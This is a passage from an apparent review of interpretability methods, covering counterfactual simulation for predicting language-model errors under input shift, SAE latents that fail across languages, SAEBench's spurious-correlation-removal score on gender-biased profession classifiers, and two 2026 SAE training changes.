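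The advantage also depended on the size of the shift. In one RAVEL experiment, the prompt contained two example cities from the same country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, and confidence predicted its errors as well as counterfactual simulation did (both about 0.93). With examples from Suriname, accuracy was 72% and the best confidence score fell to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

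### How much the causal role explains

Counterfactual simulation differs from the baselines in both its features and its method, so its lead doesn't show what the causal features contribute. The correctness probes allow a cleaner comparison because they differ only in their features. On PriceTag and RAVEL, probes on the last token and on the causal variables were equally good before the input changed. Across the six changes to PriceTag, IOI and RAVEL, the average AUC was 0.70 for the last token and 0.81 for the causal variables. Features that looked equally useful in one environment therefore differed in others, where those with a known causal role predicted correctness better.

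For MMLU and UnlearnHP, the causal variable is at the last token, so the two probes scored nearly the same. The method also matters, since over all ten changes value probing averaged 0.75, a correctness probe on the same causal variables averaged 0.78, and the better of the two usual confidence scores averaged 0.72 at its standard setting.

A strong causal effect also doesn't guarantee a good prediction. Subspaces that better reproduced the high-level model's answers after a swap generally predicted correctness better, but this relation disappeared when the swaps worked almost perfectly. Some representations in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the language model easily computes the variables they encode, whether or not its final answer is right.

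The method's main limitation is that someone must already know a correct high-level mechanism for the task. For MMLU, the researchers had a mechanism only for choosing among the options, which leaves out the subject knowledge needed for international law or abstract algebra. On the original MMLU questions, counterfactual simulation was slightly worse than confidence. Even for PriceTag, the language model seemed to take a shortcut that the high-level model lacks, answering "no" as soon as P is false without checking Q. The method would be hard to apply to recognising a cow in a photograph, which has no comparably short procedure. The search for U also assumes that a linear subspace represents each variable.

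### A relevant latent that stops working

SAE latents provide candidate features even when the mechanism is unknown, but a latent with the right meaning can still fail under shift. Kantamneni and colleagues examined why their latent-based classifiers did poorly on altered text. They considered whether the latents represented spurious cues, or represented the right concept but failed to detect it in the altered text.

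The pruning experiment from the discussion of candidate features tested the first explanation. OpenAI's o1 ranked the latents using descriptions that another model had written, and its prompt specified how the text would change.

One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English text and then in French. For this task, o1 ranked a latent for mentions of living rooms first and one for materials in scientific experiments last. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC slightly on this task and a second one. For the third, the paper reports an increase of 0.077 after pruning but concludes that the classifier needed all eight latents, so it is unclear whether pruning helped or hurt.

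These gains were small compared with the loss caused by the shift. One living-room latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text and 0.64 on French. When the researchers translated "living room" into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. Removing spurious latents could not fix this, because the failing latent was the relevant one.

An inactive latent is strong evidence against a living room in English text but weak evidence in French. The description was accurate for English, so a language model that reads only descriptions could easily miss this problem. An invariance test on labelled English and French text would be more likely to find it.

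Latents can still help reveal spurious cues. In a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's, a latent that mostly responds to punctuation had an AUC of 0.82. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. Ordinary logistic regression revealed the same cue, because the classifier responded most strongly to punctuation in other text.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

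*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for language-model SAEs, measures how cleanly an SAE can remove a spurious cue that the analyst already knows. This measure, called spurious correlation removal (SCR), automates SHIFT, a method in which a person chooses the latents to remove from a biased classifier.

One version of the test uses short professional biographies and proceeds as follows:

1. Choose two professions, such as professor and nurse. Make a biased training set in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women.
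2. Train a linear classifier to predict profession from the language model's activations. It can succeed by using gender.
3. Train a second classifier to predict gender, and select the SAE latents that contribute most to its output.
4. Set those latents to zero and measure how accurately the profession classifier works on a balanced set, where gender and profession are unrelated.

The score is

S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base).

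A_base and A_abl are the profession classifier's accuracy before and after the ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. If these are 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, then S = 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5, so the ablation recovered half of the accuracy lost to the bias. S is 0 if the ablation leaves accuracy unchanged and negative if it lowers accuracy.

A score of 0.5 could mean that the ablation removed only part of the gender information, or that it removed all of it along with some information about profession. The score is also sensitive to small changes in accuracy when the bias lowers accuracy only slightly. If A_base is 0.88 and A_oracle is 0.90, an improvement of one percentage point gives a score of 0.5.

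The automatic selection in step 3 seems a reasonable substitute for judging each latent. *SAEBench* avoids a language-model judge because of its cost and possible biases. In earlier experiments, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) found that scores with and without such a judge correlated at 0.81. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), the standard test uses only two datasets and removes ten latents.

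Actual scores can be far below 0.5. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) combined eight SAEs and removed the 20 latents most closely related to gender. The scores ranged from 0.003 to 0.066 across four pairs of professions. In the example above, a score of 0.066 would raise accuracy from 60% to about 62%.

When the eight SAEs were trained on the same activations and differed only in their starting weights, combining them worked less well than using one large SAE with the same total number of latents. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the combination contained more than 20 similar gender latents, so removing 20 left the others in place. Training each SAE instead on what the previous ones had failed to reconstruct gave the best scores for all four pairs.

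Biographies may also be an easy case, because words such as "she" reveal gender directly. The forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that SHIFT depends on latents for individual tokens in this dataset. If so, deleting gendered words from the text would be a natural baseline. One advantage of SHIFT, as a commenter on the post points out, is that inspecting the latents can expose a spurious correlation nobody had noticed.

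The automated test gives up that advantage, because the analyst names gender in advance and supplies labels for it. Invariance testing tries to discover which features are spurious, but it could not do so from the biased training set alone, where gender predicts profession perfectly. It could use two training sets in which the relation differs, such as one where 90% of professors and 10% of nurses are men and another where the shares are 70% and 30%. If the professions are equally common, a man is a professor with probability 0.9 in the first set and 0.7 in the second. Because this relation changes, the test could reject a gender latent even if no one had identified what it represents.

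SCR also measures the quality of an SAE more than it solves a practical problem, because A_oracle requires balanced data. Someone with enough balanced biographies to train a classifier could simply use that classifier.

### Changing how the SAE learns

Two papers from 2026 try to improve the latents themselves. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) address feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general one. For example, a latent for words that begin with S may come to respond only to short ones. The researchers attribute this to words that often occur together, which let the SAE use fewer latents by merging concepts.

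Their remedy is to replace each token with "…" with a probability of 0.3 before the text enters the language model. They then train the SAE on the resulting activations with the usual loss. The experiments used Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of several sizes and which, according to Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* page, do best on SCR when 20 to 200 latents are active per token. The table gives SCR scores multiplied by 100:

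| Active latents per token | Pythia 160M, ordinary → masked | Gemma-2-2B, ordinary → masked |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.8 → 20.3 | 22.8 → 21.2 |
| 40 | 25.8 → 25.0 | 23.0 → 30.1 |
| 80 | 20.1 → 27.6 | 31.3 → 30.7 |
| 160 | 8.4 → 20.2 | 28.5 → 32.8 |

Masking raised the score in five of the eight settings and lowered it slightly in the other three. The largest gain was for Pythia with 160 active latents, where the ordinary SAE performed unusually poorly. The paper gives no error margins for these scores, so small differences may be noise.

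Narayanaswamy and colleagues also tested classifiers on the eight altered datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. With 20 active latents, masking improved the average AUC by 1.48% for Pythia and 2.4% for Gemma, but classifiers on the full activations were still better. Random masking hides words without changing which concepts occur together across documents. For example, if every professor in the training text is a man, the text still has no examples of female professors after 30% of its words are replaced with dots.

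Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, change the SAE's structure instead of its data. Each latent has an encoder vector w, which detects a concept, and a decoder vector d, which adds the concept to the reconstruction. In ordinary SAEs, the product w · d is close to 1 for many latents and close to 0 for many others. Latents with higher products were more likely to reappear in another SAE. Aligned training therefore forces the product to be exactly 1 by setting

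w = a + d · (1 − a · d) / ‖d‖²,

where a is a vector that the SAE learns freely. For example, a = (1, 0) and d = (0.6, 0.8) give w = (1.24, 0.32), and w · d = 1. Apart from the bias term, an activation that consists only of d then produces a latent value of 1, which is the amount needed to reconstruct it.

The constraint reduced the share of dead latents from about 20% to almost none in small SAEs that penalise large codes. It also made dictionaries from different random seeds more similar, so a selected latent is more likely to have a counterpart in another run.

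The SCR results depended on the language model. With 65,000 latents, aligned training did better on Pythia 160M at every sparsity level. On Gemma-2-2B, ordinary training was slightly better up to about 110 active latents per token, and above that aligned training was better by a growing margin. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that alignment helps more when the SAE has to be more selective about which latents it activates. Their Gemma results are evidence against this, because alignment helped only when more latents were active, which makes the SAE less selective.
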